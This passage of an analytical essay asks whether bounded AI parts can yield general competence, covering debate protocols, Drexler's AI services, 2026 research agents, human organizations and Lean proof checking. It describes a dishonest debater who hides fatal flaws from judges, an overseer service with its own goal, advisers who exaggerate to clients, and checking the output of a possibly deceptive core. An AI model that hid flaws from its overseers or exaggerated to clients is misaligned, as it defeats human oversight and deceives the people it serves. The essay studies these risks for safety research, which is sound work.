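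OpenAI tried a larger version in 2021, with models based on GPT-3 that summarized whole books. A model summarized short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on up to a single summary of the book. The results were generally sensible, but only about 5% matched the quality of summaries written by people. A tree suits this task because most passages make sense on their own. It does badly when a detail in chapter two becomes important only in the last chapter, because the model is likely to leave that detail out when it summarizes chapter two.

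Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have had similarly mixed results. Splitting helped with long multiplications but not with questions that link several facts. Formal proof is more encouraging, because Lean checks every part that a system like Seed-Prover 1.5 fills in. Each lemma is also self-contained, since its statement includes everything needed to prove it. But a large language model still has to sketch the whole proof first, which may require most of the insight.

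These trees also differ from HCH in the knowledge each member has. A language model asked only one small question about groups with 15 elements can still recall Sylow's theorems from its training. Even if a tree of such calls were excellent at algebra, that wouldn't show that workers who had never studied it could do the same. A better test would be to train a model only on text from before some concept was invented, and then check whether a large tree of calls could arrive at the concept when a single long run could not.

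### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Even if a problem splits well, someone has to judge whether the pieces support the answer. Barnes and Christiano tested debate on physics questions with human debaters and judges, and in 2020 reported a problem they could not fix. A dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side can find. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem and think it may also limit Christiano's trees.

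They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. Fast tests show that it is not prime, but nobody has found its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime because it has no factors below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can't say which without doing much of the work of factoring. The dishonest debater can then keep splitting each range in two. After 20 rounds there are about a million ranges, and almost all of them contain no factor, so checking one at random will almost certainly reveal nothing wrong.

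An honest argument can look the same to a judge as a dishonest one, because it may also be long, with every step essential, and its opponent can insist that there is a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can rely on this kind of checking only when the argument is short enough to search for a flaw, or robust enough that a few flaws would not matter. In a tree of honest workers, an accidental mistake could be just as hard to find.

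They also point out that experts are often rightly confident of things they could not prove to a layperson in a reasonable time. The expert's concepts make the argument short, and without them it can become enormous. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes a similar point about AI systems, whose own computation may be short even when the version a person can check is too long to write out. Hugh had the same difficulty with the algebra exercise, except that here someone already knows the answer.

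Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, offer a partial solution. Their debate has two unequal roles:

1. The prover answers the question and splits the argument for its answer into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
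4. They continue with that subclaim in the same way, until they reach one that a person can judge. The prover gains points when it is right about the estimator's errors and loses points when it is wrong.

Suppose the prover claims that RSA-2048 is prime and splits the possible values of its smallest factor into ten ranges. The estimator knows that one range contains the factor but not which one, so it gives each range a 90% chance of being empty. If the prover picks a range at random and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points the other time. It gains nothing on average, so a flaw that neither side can find no longer helps the prover.

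Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can always hold off a dishonest prover in this way, with computing power comparable to the prover's, but an honest prover needs a stable argument. An argument has stability ρ if its conclusion has at most a ρ·ε chance of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies find this has a ρ of 4. If a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims, ρ is 10. The theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because of a flawed definition of stability, and three of its authors corrected it.

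The guarantee is much weaker for the long chains of reasoning that mathematics and engineering often need. If the prover halves an argument of 1,024 essential steps ten times, each halving has a ρ of 2, and the paper's formula raises the limit on the estimator's work by a factor of about four million. Writing out the whole argument and checking every step would take less work. The protocol also rejects some correct arguments, because it cannot distinguish unstable true arguments from unstable false ones.

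The honest prover is sure to win only if it can also answer every question that its own decomposition raises. So the protocol may help a limited judge get correct answers from a capable learned core, but it is no reason to think that limited parts could replace that core.

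## Research automated by bounded AI services

The people in Christiano's tree know little and have only minutes to think. Eric Drexler, whose plan prompted Soares's dilemma, allows each part of his system to know a great deal and to be better at its job than any human, and limits only the job. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a world of AI services, systems that each deliver a bounded result for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A translation service, one of his examples, benefits from knowing history, psychology and chemistry, but each job starts with one text and ends with another.

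### From narrow services to general competence

Drexler begins with AI research, because researchers already work through it as a series of separate tasks, such as choosing a network design, setting a score and testing the result. His argument that AI can take over the whole series is short:

1. Advances in AI will let people automate or speed up every human task, a little at a time.
2. The AI research tasks that people still do are human tasks.
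3. So advances in AI will let people automate or speed up every AI research task, a little at a time.

The first step is a hypothesis, as Drexler acknowledges, and someone who doubts that AI can do open-ended research would reject it. Even if the conclusion is true, narrow systems might not do the work, since a single general agent could take over the tasks one by one.

Drexler has a different argument for narrow systems. No single service needs every skill, as long as the collection of services can add a skill when somebody asks for it. Adding a skill is itself a bounded task, so one of the services can develop new ones. If a hospital asks for something that no existing service does, the development service builds one that does. The collection could then eventually perform any task, although no single service could, and Drexler thinks this amounts to general intelligence. He calls it comprehensive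 AI services, or CAIS.

Drexler pictures the space of possible tasks as a surface and the services as tiles that cover it. When a task falls into a gap, a slower and more expensive service trains a new system to fill it. If that fails, research services look for new network designs and training methods. To choose a service, a network could represent tasks and services as points in one numerical space and pick the service closest to the task. Online shops already match customers to products this way, and he cites an algorithm that finds 100 near neighbors among more than ten million points in milliseconds.

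Progress can speed up in this scheme without any system rewriting itself. Development services produce better training methods, and engineers or other services use these to build the next development services. Drexler writes that people can participate in a research task, guide it by setting objectives and judging results, or monitor it for danger. Only participation slows the work, so he thinks people could keep guiding and monitoring research even if it became very fast.

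### One development cycle

Suppose a laboratory wants software that counts tumor cells in microscope images. Drexler lists the development stages such a request would go through. The table applies them to this example, with illustrative inputs and scores.

| Stage | What the service sees | What it returns | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | The laboratory's request, sample images, answers to its own questions | A specification | Whether the staff agree that this is what they wanted |
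| Design | The specification, a library of earlier designs | Several network designs and training methods | Accuracy and cost of the networks after training |
| Train | One design, labelled images | A trained network | Errors on labelled images held back from training |
| Test | The network, images that no earlier stage has seen | A list of failures | Number of real failures it finds |
| Deploy | One image at a time | A cell count | Agreement with spot checks by the staff |

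After deployment, a monitoring service collects the staff's corrections and sends them back for an upgrade.

Each service receives only what its job requires. The deployed network has no access to the design library, and the testing service has no access to the laboratory's messages. People can read what the services send each other, even if they can't read the networks themselves. Drexler thinks developers can also limit a service by making its model smaller, erasing its memory after each job, or optimizing it harder. He argues that strong optimization for a bounded task removes whatever doesn't help with it, so the parts of a well-optimized system have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". Whether narrow jobs limit a model's aims is a separate question from whether narrow services can do the research.

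In this example, the training and counting services are clearly narrow, but the proposing and designing services may not be. The proposing service has to understand requests from clients in any field. The designing service can search through variations on known designs, but some requests will need a design unlike any in the library. In 2019, automated searches for network designs worked only within limits people had set, and Drexler expected that new kinds of search and fundamental innovations would depend on human insight for some time. The program searches that Gideoni and colleagues ran years later also depended on people, who had to choose the form of the answer.

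Drexler expects a broad development service to work by delegating to narrower ones. This avoids the need for a generally competent system only if the part that delegates can also be narrow.

Drexler is more specific about scoring services that give advice. Suppose an adviser has a plan worth 10 units to a client, and an honest description persuades the client half the time, while an exaggerated one does so 90% of the time. If engineers score the adviser on what happens afterwards, the honest description scores 5 on average and the exaggerated one scores 9. If they score it on how well the plan would work if the client accepted it, both score 10, so exaggeration gains nothing. Drexler warns that competition for clients could still favor advisers that say appealing things. The better score is also harder to calculate, because engineers observe results only for the plans that clients accept.

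### Objections from Ngo and Shah

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo agrees with Drexler that AI services will probably replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single system that does everything better than humans. He is much more doubtful about what happens later, because he thinks powerful services are hard to make individually safe and weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

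One of Ngo's examples is his own post. To write it, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had formed through conversations and reading and revised as he wrote. He didn't see how one service could understand a high-level idea while another wrote the essay about it. Ngo accepts that a very capable system might have modules, but expects training to find better ones than people can specify or understand. He adds that if any component that does useful computation counts as a service, then each lobe of the human brain is one, and the whole brain can still be dangerous.

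He also points out that people use mostly the same mental faculties for all their tasks. If many services need the same faculties, it would be more efficient to build one system that has them. A system that could also learn new tasks as quickly as people do would be more efficient still, but it would no longer be a service in Drexler's sense.

Ngo's other main objection concerns the overseer, the service that combines all the others to carry out new tasks. It would need a broad understanding of the world, and it might have to follow a complicated plan to the end, which is hard to reconcile with a time limit. An overseer with its own goal could use every other service to pursue it. Ngo guessed that Drexler would want to build the overseer from bounded services too. In that case, they would disagree about whether such an overseer could compete with a unified one.

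Competition could also push people out of the system. If a chief executive can't improve on the strategy one AI suggests or the way another carries it out, the company has no reason to keep them. It might then give the combined system an open-ended goal such as maximizing shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it a more relevant threat than others.

Rohin Shah, who wrote a widely discussed summary of *Reframing Superintelligence*, reached a similar view of the long run. He expected services to come first, because structured systems tend to be available sooner and need less computing power. But in both computer vision and language processing, networks trained on the whole task had usually beaten systems that people had divided into stages. He therefore expected a single general agent, once someone could build it, to outperform a collection of services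 at most tasks.

In the comments under the summary, Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, asked Shah how to build a service that predicts how disruptive a new technology will be. There are few past examples to train on, and new technologies create situations unlike earlier ones. A general reasoner might be able to make such predictions, but a world with general reasoners would have little need for narrow services. Shah replied that he had no detailed account of how to build such a service and was relying on the general trend of AI handling increasingly complex tasks.

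Dai also asked about long-term planning. Drexler's report includes services that suggest strategies to leaders, so someone could combine such a planner with other services and leave out the people who choose between its plans. Shah thought long-term planning was harder than other tasks because the methods of the time produced systems that optimize over a limited period, but he said he didn't really know why he expected the difficulty to last. Both considered this an important disagreement, and Dai did not find Drexler's arguments on it convincing.

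### One model for many tasks

When Drexler published his report in 2019, engineers usually trained a separate network for each task. They soon began to train one very large network, called a foundation model, on general data and adapt it to each task with a little extra training. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a post from 2023, argues that this change alters the economics of services.

The post gives an example in which automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion. Automating 100 tasks would then cost $100 trillion, and companies would work through them slowly, starting with the most profitable. If instead a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs $1 billion, the first task still costs $1 trillion, but all 100 cost about $1.1 trillion. Automation would then go quickly from almost no tasks to almost all of them, whereas Drexler's report had suggested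 a gradual spread.

Specialized services would still make sense, because a large general model is expensive to run. A company that only needs translation can compress the model and lose little. But most of these services would be built from a few foundation models, and a fault in one of those models could carry over to every service built from it. On the other hand, only a few firms could afford to build foundation models, which might make the models easier to control.

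Adapting services from a common model weakens one of Drexler's safety arguments more than it weakens his argument about competence. He wanted different systems to propose, criticize and test each other's work, and said these checks would be independent only if the systems were diverse. Services adapted from one model can do different jobs and still make the same mistakes, as copies of one model did in the voting experiments.

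A commenter on the 2023 post went further, saying that AI was moving toward one huge system that acts as a unified entity, and that GPT-4 was already more unified than one would expect from Drexler's writing.

### Drexler after GPT-4

Drexler revisited his report in 2023 and conceded part of this. He had imagined specialized systems doing specialized jobs, but language models had shown that one general technology could translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions. This significantly, but in his view not decisively, weakened his earlier claim that a general agent would be more complicated to build than a collection of services. He also thought language models might make general agents easier to develop than he had expected, and that a model trained to imitate people could readily behave like the worst kind of agent.

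Drexler kept his main claim, that people don't need unified agents to get general competence. In his view, broad knowledge makes specialists easier to create, because developers can adapt a general model to a role with extra training or a prompt. Many of the specialists he now had in mind were therefore general models in limited roles.

Drexler develops this idea in *Orchestrating Intelligence*, an essay from June 2025. He describes knowledge as a small core of general principles surrounded by increasingly specialized fields, each with its own core. Some models coordinate others, and he writes that in such a system "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role". This is his answer to Ngo's overseer, but only the overseer's role is specialized. A model that coordinates work in every field still needs general competence.

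Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World* describes how such a system would carry out a large project. Several models propose competing plans and criticize each other's. People choose among the plans with advice from other models. Specialized systems carry out the chosen plan in bounded tasks, each with its own budget and authority, and others assess the results so that people can revise the plan. Drexler compares this to how institutions work, and notes that human organizations have sent spacecraft to the Moon although no single person understood everything involved.

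In the same essay, he says that systems with several components have become dominant and takes this as support for his view. This is not strong evidence, because a general model with a command line and a hand-written loop around it also has several components. In Liu and Han's comparison of coding agents, those other components mattered much less than the model.

Like Drexler, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), which Yann LeCun co-wrote, favors specialized AI, and it argues that artificial general intelligence is a flawed idea. But its proposal is about what researchers should aim for, and doesn't settle how the most capable research systems work.

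### Research agents in 2026

By 2026, AI companies were using AI for much of their own research, so Drexler's prediction can be compared with what they built.

In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the research priorities. Help Net Security reports in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

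These tasks are bounded in Drexler's sense because they have a stated result and limited time. In his terms, OpenAI's staff guide the research when they set priorities, but they participate in it when they intervene in a task under way. Drexler thought people could give up participating. OpenAI's figure counts only successful tasks, so it leaves out those that failed despite help or because they lacked it.

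OpenAI defines the intern only by what it can do, so the definition would fit either a set of specialized services or one general model in a harness, which is how OpenAI built Codex.

Anthropic describes a similar change in *When AI builds itself*. It is handing a growing share of AI development to its own models, though it says they cannot yet design and develop a successor entirely by themselves. The company also publishes an index of the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put this share at 26% for August, up from less than 1% in February.

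The rise is large enough that some of it is probably real, but Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. A model rating how much of a job another copy did may misjudge which part was hard in the same way that copy did. As an outside check, people could rate a sample of the same jobs without seeing the model's ratings.

Anthropic's index covers Claude, a family of general models, rather than separately trained experimenters, programmers and critics. In Drexler's cycle, the same family could propose an experiment, write the code, run the training and examine the result, with a different prompt for each job. The training run would still be ordinary software and would produce a separate network. So some of the boundaries in Drexler's table remain, but they separate jobs rather than kinds of competence.

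In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested the whole process more directly. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results. A further run on one question with GPT-5.6 Sol ended in much the same way.

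Two questions are a very small sample, and researchers may judge rival answers to their own questions too harshly. The result still fits Meyerson and colleagues' distinction between execution and insight, and it counts slightly against the idea that a general learned core is enough for research, at least for the cores available in mid-2026. It doesn't show that narrower parts would have done better, since nobody ran a collection of them on the same questions.

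Separately trained parts, such as those in Seed-Prover 1.5, are more common in mathematics. A checker can automatically score millions of attempts at a formal proof, so training a specialist is relatively cheap. The proposing stage in Drexler's cycle has no such checker, and companies use a general model for roles like that.

When GPT-6 Astra wrote the Breakout network and the programs for the ARC-AGI-3 games, it did on a small scale what Drexler wanted from a development service. Once built, the Breakout network does one narrow job and runs without Astra. Drexler was right that an automated development process can produce narrow products. But Soares's dilemma is about the developer, which in both examples was a general model.

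### Small models in agent systems

Companies could still replace the general model with small ones in the easier roles. Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2025), a team led by NVIDIA researchers, argue for this in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*. They point out that agents mostly use a language model for a few repetitive jobs, such as reading a command's output or filling in a form, which need little of what a large model can do. They define a small model as one that can run on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 meant most models with fewer than 10 billion weights. They estimate that running a model with 7 billion weights takes a tenth to a thirtieth of the resources needed for one with 70 to 175 billion.

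In one method for converting an agent from a large model to small specialist models, engineers record the large model's calls, remove private data, sort the calls into groups of similar jobs, and train a small model on each group. They repeat this as the agent's work changes. The specialists therefore learn from a general model's behavior and can pick up any habits that show up in its answers.

Belcak and colleagues estimated the share of calls that small models could take over in three open-source agents: about 60% in MetaGPT, which divides software development between simulated employees, 40% in Open Operator, which automates work in a web browser, and 70% in Cradle, which operates programs by looking at the screen. These are judgments about the kinds of calls the agents make. The researchers did not build the converted agents and measure how well they worked.

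If small models handled 60% of an agent's calls at a twentieth of the cost, the agent would cost 43% of what it did before. But Belcak and colleagues would for now leave some of MetaGPT's calls to a large model, including those for planning, debugging and decisions about a program's overall structure. A company could move most of its calls to specialists and still rely on a general model for the work that decides whether the project succeeds.

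In the experiments with MAKER and X-evolve, small models also did well once people had supplied a plan or an exact scorer. But those experiments used small models for every call, so they don't show how well a system that mixes small and large models would do.

A better test would start with a research agent that works well and replace its general model with a trained specialist in one role at a time, keeping the budget the same. If performance did not drop in any role, including the one that decides what to investigate next, the result would strongly support Drexler's original model. If performance dropped only in that role, a company could run thousands of specialized services and still depend on one general learned core.

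## Human organizations as assemblies of bounded parts

Drexler's example of the Moon missions relies on the familiar fact that companies, markets and sciences do things no member could do alone, and that most members know little about the whole. If thousands of people with limited knowledge can build an airliner that none of them fully understands, perhaps thousands of limited AI systems could do equally difficult work without a general thinker among them.

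### Pins, tin and watches

The economists Adam Smith and Friedrich Hayek, and Herbert Simon, who studied organizations and problem-solving, each explained how a group can do more than its members can alone. Each explanation depends on a condition that some problems don't meet.

Smith's *Of the Division of Labor* (1776), the opening chapter of *The Wealth of Nations*, describes a small pin factory. Making a pin took about 18 operations, such as drawing out the wire, cutting it and grinding the point. Ten men shared these operations and made more than 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each. Smith thought an untrained man working alone could not make 20 pins in a day, and perhaps not even one. He credited the difference to practice, to the time saved by not switching jobs, and to machines, which he thought people invent more readily when they concentrate on one operation. The comparison exaggerates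 the effect of division alone, because the lone man has no training and doesn't know how to use the machinery.

Smith's condition for dividing labor is that the operations recur steadily. He thought farming could not be divided as finely as manufacturing, because ploughing, sowing and reaping come at different times of year and the same person often does them all.

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, was concerned with knowledge that nobody can collect in one place. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a manager knows which machine is standing idle. These facts change too quickly, and vary too much from place to place, for a central planner to use them, so Hayek wanted to leave decisions to the "man on the spot". That person still needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and prices provide it. Suppose a tin mine closes:

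1. Tin becomes scarcer and its price rises.
2. Manufacturers who use tin use less of it, or switch to substitutes.
3. The substitutes become scarcer, and their users adjust as well.

Tens of thousands of people may use less tin even though only a handful know about the mine. A single mind could have worked out this adjustment only if it had all the facts.

Prices can coordinate an economy because people can act on them without knowing what caused them. A manufacturer can respond to a higher tin price by using less tin, but can't learn from the price how to make a better alloy. Hayek accepted that a body of well-chosen experts might be best placed to gather scientific knowledge. His argument for prices is therefore much stronger for coordinating what people already know than for discovering something new.

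In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) asked why complex systems so often consist of parts within parts. He imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who make watches of 1,000 pieces each. When the phone rings, an unfinished assembly falls apart. Tempus builds each watch in one go, whereas Hora builds stable units of ten pieces, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch.

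If the chance of an interruption is p for each piece added, then finishing an assembly of n pieces takes

((1 − p)^(−n) − 1)/p

additions on average. With p = 0.01, Tempus needs about 2.3 million additions for a watch. Hora has 111 small assemblies to finish, at 10.6 additions each, or about 1,170 in total. At a minute per addition, Hora needs 20 hours and Tempus needs more than four years, working day and night. Simon estimated that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora, but he undercounted Hora's work by about half, and the ratio is closer to 2,000.

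Simon applied the same idea to solving problems. A safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings, takes about 50 billion billion attempts to open by guesswork. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, it takes about 500, because each dial can be set separately. In the experiments with MAKER, people had supplied something like the clicks, because the plan specified the right next move. Someone who has never studied algebra and must prove a theorem about groups has no such signal that a step is right.

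Simon called a system nearly decomposable if its parts affect each other much less than the pieces inside each part affect one another. In the short run, each part behaves almost independently, and in the long run it depends on the others only in an aggregate way. His example is a building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions inside them. The temperature evens out within each room in hours, but takes days to even out across the whole building. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough. He thought departments in an organization work in much the same way, since people talk mostly to colleagues in their own department.

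Simon said that systems that divide well into parts are very rare among all conceivable ones but common in nature, because systems with stable intermediate parts can form much faster. This weakens the analogy between organizations and AI. If organizations mostly form around work that divides well, their success is weak evidence that an arbitrary research problem would divide too.

Herbert Simon held that even the most insightful problem-solving needs no special faculty, only trial and error made selective by feedback and past experience. That could be true without settling whether general competence needs a general core. AlphaProof also works by selective trial and error, but most of its selectivity comes from one large trained network.

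### Groups and their best members

Dividing labor clearly produces more pins. Whether a group can also think better than its ablest member is harder to establish.

In 2010, Anita Woolley and colleagues reported in *Science* on 699 people who had worked in groups of two to five. Groups that did well on one kind of task tended to do well on others, which suggested that groups themselves have a general "collective intelligence". It was only weakly related to the average intelligence of the members or that of the most intelligent member, and more strongly related to how well members read other people's emotions and how evenly they took turns speaking.

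Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta tested this in 2017 with 312 people and found almost the opposite. Individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, and turn-taking did not help. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed data from several earlier studies and doubted that they showed a single general factor. Both sides were asking why some groups outperform others, so settling the dispute would not show that a group can solve problems beyond its best member. The tasks were also short, and none took months to understand.

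Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of a large IBM operating system in the 1960s, wrote about longer work in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). He argued that adding programmers to a late project makes it later, because experienced staff have to stop and train them and the number of pairs who may need to talk grows faster than the team. Ten people form 45 pairs, and 20 people form 190. Brooks also thought a large system needs a consistent design, which should come from one person or very few people and can then be carried out by many. This resembles Meyerson and colleagues' division between insight and execution, but Brooks does not split the insight among many people.

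Mathematics offers a more favourable case. In January 2009, the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited readers of his blog to look together for a new proof of a known theorem, the density Hales–Jewett theorem. He hoped the hard thinking could be spread over many connected people, so that nobody had to think very hard. Gowers and Michael Nielsen later reported in *Nature* that 27 people had written about 800 substantive comments in 37 days, and that the main problem was essentially solved by then. This is good evidence that a group can be fast. But the participants included some of the world's best mathematicians, among them Gowers and Terence Tao, and everyone could read everything, so nobody was limited to a narrow piece.

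In 2013, Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by less than 70 million. A later project in this series, which Gowers had named Polymath, improved Zhang's method step by step until the bound was 4,680. James Maynard then found a different method that reduced it to 600, and the group used his method to reach 246. The group refined methods very well, but the two largest changes of method came from Zhang and Maynard, who had each worked alone.

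A 1999 chess game is a closer example of a crowd of limited parts. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played over the internet against anyone who wanted to vote on the next move. More than 50,000 people took part, and they had a day for each move and recommendations from four young expert players. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, and later said he had never put as much effort into any other game. Most of the voters would have lost to him quickly on their own, so the crowd played far better than its average member would have.

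However, for much of the game, the voters followed one adviser, the 15-year-old Irina Krush, who did her own analysis and chose among the many lines that others had worked out on a public forum and with computers. The team probably played better than Krush would have alone, but it lost to a single stronger player.

### Wentworth's argument

In 2022, John Wentworth argued that experience with organizations is already evidence against trying to make AI safe by splitting up hard problems. He was deliberately one-sided, and said his considered opinions were usually kinder. But he thought anyone who had worked for some years in a company with more than a dozen people would know that humans are bad at dividing intellectual work.

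Wentworth accepts that many problems divide well, as production does on an assembly line or in a competitive market with interchangeable products. But he objects to relying on division in general. Aligning AI this way means repeatedly splitting the problem into smaller subproblems, and a single one that people can't split without missing something crucial may ruin the result. If each subproblem has a 99.9% chance of splitting well, independently of the others, the chance that all the subproblems in a 2,000-subproblem project split well is only about 14%.

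One of Wentworth's examples is a business owner who needs a contract but doesn't know the law, and so relies on a lawyer who doesn't know what the owner wants. Wentworth expects that an owner who is also an expert in contracts would usually write a much better one. For centuries people have had strong financial reasons to solve this problem, and he thinks they still have no good general solution.

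An engineer who joined the discussion said that ten people on his teams could design a better device than any one of them, but only by explaining things to each other until their knowledge largely overlapped. Sometimes the best solution to a problem with a laser was to change an algorithm, and someone who knew only about lasers would not have found it. Replacing the ten people with a hundred who each spent a tenth of the time would have wrecked the project. In Simon's terms, the parts of the work interacted too strongly to be handled separately.

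One commenter objected that groups obviously accomplish things that individuals can't, and that startups with more employees tend to sell for more. Wentworth answered that a group of 100 can always match one person's month of work by letting one member do it, which doesn't show that a group can succeed when no member does a large share of the thinking. He also thought that a startup's success usually leads to hiring, not the reverse. Another commenter guessed from a few software projects that a team's output grows with the square root of its size, so that 100 people do ten times as much as one. On that estimate, larger teams produce more in total but less per person.

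Rohin Shah replied that a human organization has to teach an elaborate procedure to every employee, whereas developers need to teach it only once if every member is a copy of one model. If a procedure takes a year to learn, 10,000 employees need 10,000 years of training between them, but 10,000 copies need only one. Wentworth accepted this and added that if it was the reason to expect AI organizations to do better, it should be central to the proposals, and researchers should already be testing such procedures on people.

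Wei Dai stressed a different advantage, that copies can share the same interests. He noted that economic theories of why firms exist, and why they are inefficient, assume that participants want different things. If participants wanted the same things, most of the inefficiency in these models would disappear. Wentworth replied that he had worked in startups of about 20 people who were broadly on the same side but still had plenty of trouble coordinating. He thought much of the difficulty was a lack of information, especially about whose contribution had led to which result.

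A story from one shared house supports him. During the pandemic, the housemates spent hours each week negotiating rules about contact with other people. They trusted each other's honesty, but the negotiations stopped being a burden only when they began to charge each other a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection. As in Hayek's example of tin, the price gave people information they could not easily get otherwise. Dai granted this, but still asked why copies with shared aims and almost unlimited free labor would not overcome the problem. Shah had similarly argued that a tree of copies could be vastly larger than any human bureaucracy and could use different strategies. Wentworth replied that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that he saw no particular reason to expect this to reverse at enormous sizes.

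Nobody had built an organization of identical, cooperative members, so all three men were extrapolating. The teams of language models that Kim and colleagues later tested are a first approximation of one. The agents had no careers to protect, but they still did much worse than a single agent at planning in Minecraft, where messages between them used up the budget. This favours Wentworth's view that conflicting interests are not the main problem. It is only weak evidence against Shah's view, because nobody had trained the agents in an elaborate shared procedure.

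Wentworth's strict condition also applies less to organizations in general than to the safety method he was discussing, in which no part may do much thinking by itself. A university can give an indivisible problem to one person for as long as it takes. Andrew Wiles, for example, worked mostly alone for about seven years on his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, although he relied heavily on others' earlier work.

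### Members who can leave their roles

The main weakness of the analogy is that every part of a human organization is a general reasoner. A person in a narrow job still understands language, notices when an instruction makes no sense, and can learn a different job. An organization of such people can't show that general competence comes from narrow parts, because each person already has it.

In an example from Smith's chapter, early steam engines needed a boy to open and close a valve each time the piston rose or fell. One boy, who wanted to play with his friends, noticed that the valve would open and close without him if he tied it with a string to another part of the machine. His job was so narrow that a piece of string could do it, but the improvement came from abilities that the job didn't require and the string didn't have.

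Elsewhere in *The Wealth of Nations*, Smith worried that a person who spends a lifetime on a few simple operations has no reason to use their understanding and gradually loses the habit. This is in tension with his claim that narrow jobs encourage invention. If he was right about both, an organization can use its members' general ability to improve its narrow jobs, but those jobs also weaken that ability over time.

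Workers sometimes protest by working to rule, doing exactly what the regulations require and nothing more. The work usually slows down badly, which shows how much they contribute outside their formal roles. Hayek similarly pointed out that even a highly mechanized plant keeps running through constant small adjustments, such as one supplier stepping in when another fails to deliver. He argued that economic problems arise only because circumstances change, which implies that rules are enough as long as nothing unexpected happens.

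When people have reduced a role completely to rules, as with pin-making and payroll, they can usually hand it to a machine. The machines are cheaper and more reliable than people at these tasks, but nobody has seen a collection of payroll programs take up a new line of business by itself.

Markets provide the best evidence for the other side. In 1993, the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder simulated an auction in which computer traders made random offers, except that they could not trade at a loss. The traders still captured nearly all the possible gains from trade, about as much as human traders did. Almost all the competence was in the rules of the auction. But the market, like MAKER, solved a problem that people had already put into a suitable form. The experimenters had chosen the goods, the traders' costs and the format of an offer.

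To show that generality can arise from narrow parts, an organization would have to solve unforeseen problems in several fields using only narrow parts, including those that divide up the work. An easier experiment with people could give partial evidence. Two similar groups would face the same unexpected problems, one following a written procedure exactly and the other free to depart from it whenever that seemed sensible. If the groups did equally well, the procedure would probably hold much of the competence. If only the first group failed, the freedom to improvise would have been essential. The test is imperfect, because people use general understanding even to read a procedure.

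Organizations show that general reasoners can accomplish a great deal together when each has limited time, knowledge and authority. This supports Drexler's later picture of general models in limited roles better than his original picture of narrow services.

### Aims that no member holds

An organization can also pursue something that none of its members wants. Smith writes in his second chapter that no human wisdom foresaw or intended the wealth that the division of labor produced. The division of labor grew slowly out of people's habit of trading. Hayek notes that people who respond to prices usually don't know why they are led to do what they do. The unintended result was good in these cases, as both men recognized.

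The same mechanism can have bad results. Wentworth thinks that most bureaucrats are decent people trying to help, and that bureaucracies still go wrong because of which behaviours survive in them. Suppose a bank closes the branches that issue the fewest loans each year and copies the practices of those that issue the most. Some managers are slightly less careful than others about whether customers can repay, perhaps without noticing it, and so issue more loans. After several years, careless lending will be normal throughout the bank, although nobody decided on it and most of the staff would object if asked. An inspector who read every job description and interviewed every manager might find nothing wrong. The tendency comes from the rule for closing branches, which looks harmless but selects for careless lending.

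## What a formal checker settles about an untrusted core

The bank's inspector could have caught the careless lending by examining the loans instead of the managers. In some kinds of work, a check on the results can be so strict that nobody needs to know anything about the person or program that produced them. This is the best reply to step 5 of the argument for a general core, the claim that a shell constrains a component's outputs but not its aim. The aim does stay unknown, but a result verified by a small trusted program is correct regardless of that aim.

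### How Lean checks a proof

Lean, the language in which AlphaProof writes its proofs, keeps the search for a proof apart from the check:

1. Someone states the theorem in Lean's formal language.
2. A person or a program looks for a proof by any method at all.
3. Lean expands the proof into elementary logical steps.
4. The kernel, a small program at the centre of Lean, compares each step with a fixed set of rules. It accepts the proof only if every step follows and together they yield exactly the stated theorem.

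A proof that some prime number is greater than 100 can consist of one such number and the calculations that confirm it. If a model trying to deceive people offers 119, the kernel rejects the proof because 119 is 7 times 17, however persuasive the model's explanation is. If the same model offers 101, the proof is valid regardless of the model's motives.

People still have to trust the kernel, because a bug in it could let a false theorem through. It is short enough for experts to read, and programmers have written independent kernels that can recheck the same proof. People also have to trust the axioms a proof assumes. Lean's main mathematical library uses three standard ones, but a proof can introduce more, or use the placeholder "sorry" in place of a missing step. A Lean command lists everything a proof assumes, including these additions. A Lean file can also run code when Lean processes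 it, so a careful user keeps the theorem in a file that the model can't edit and rechecks the finished proof separately.

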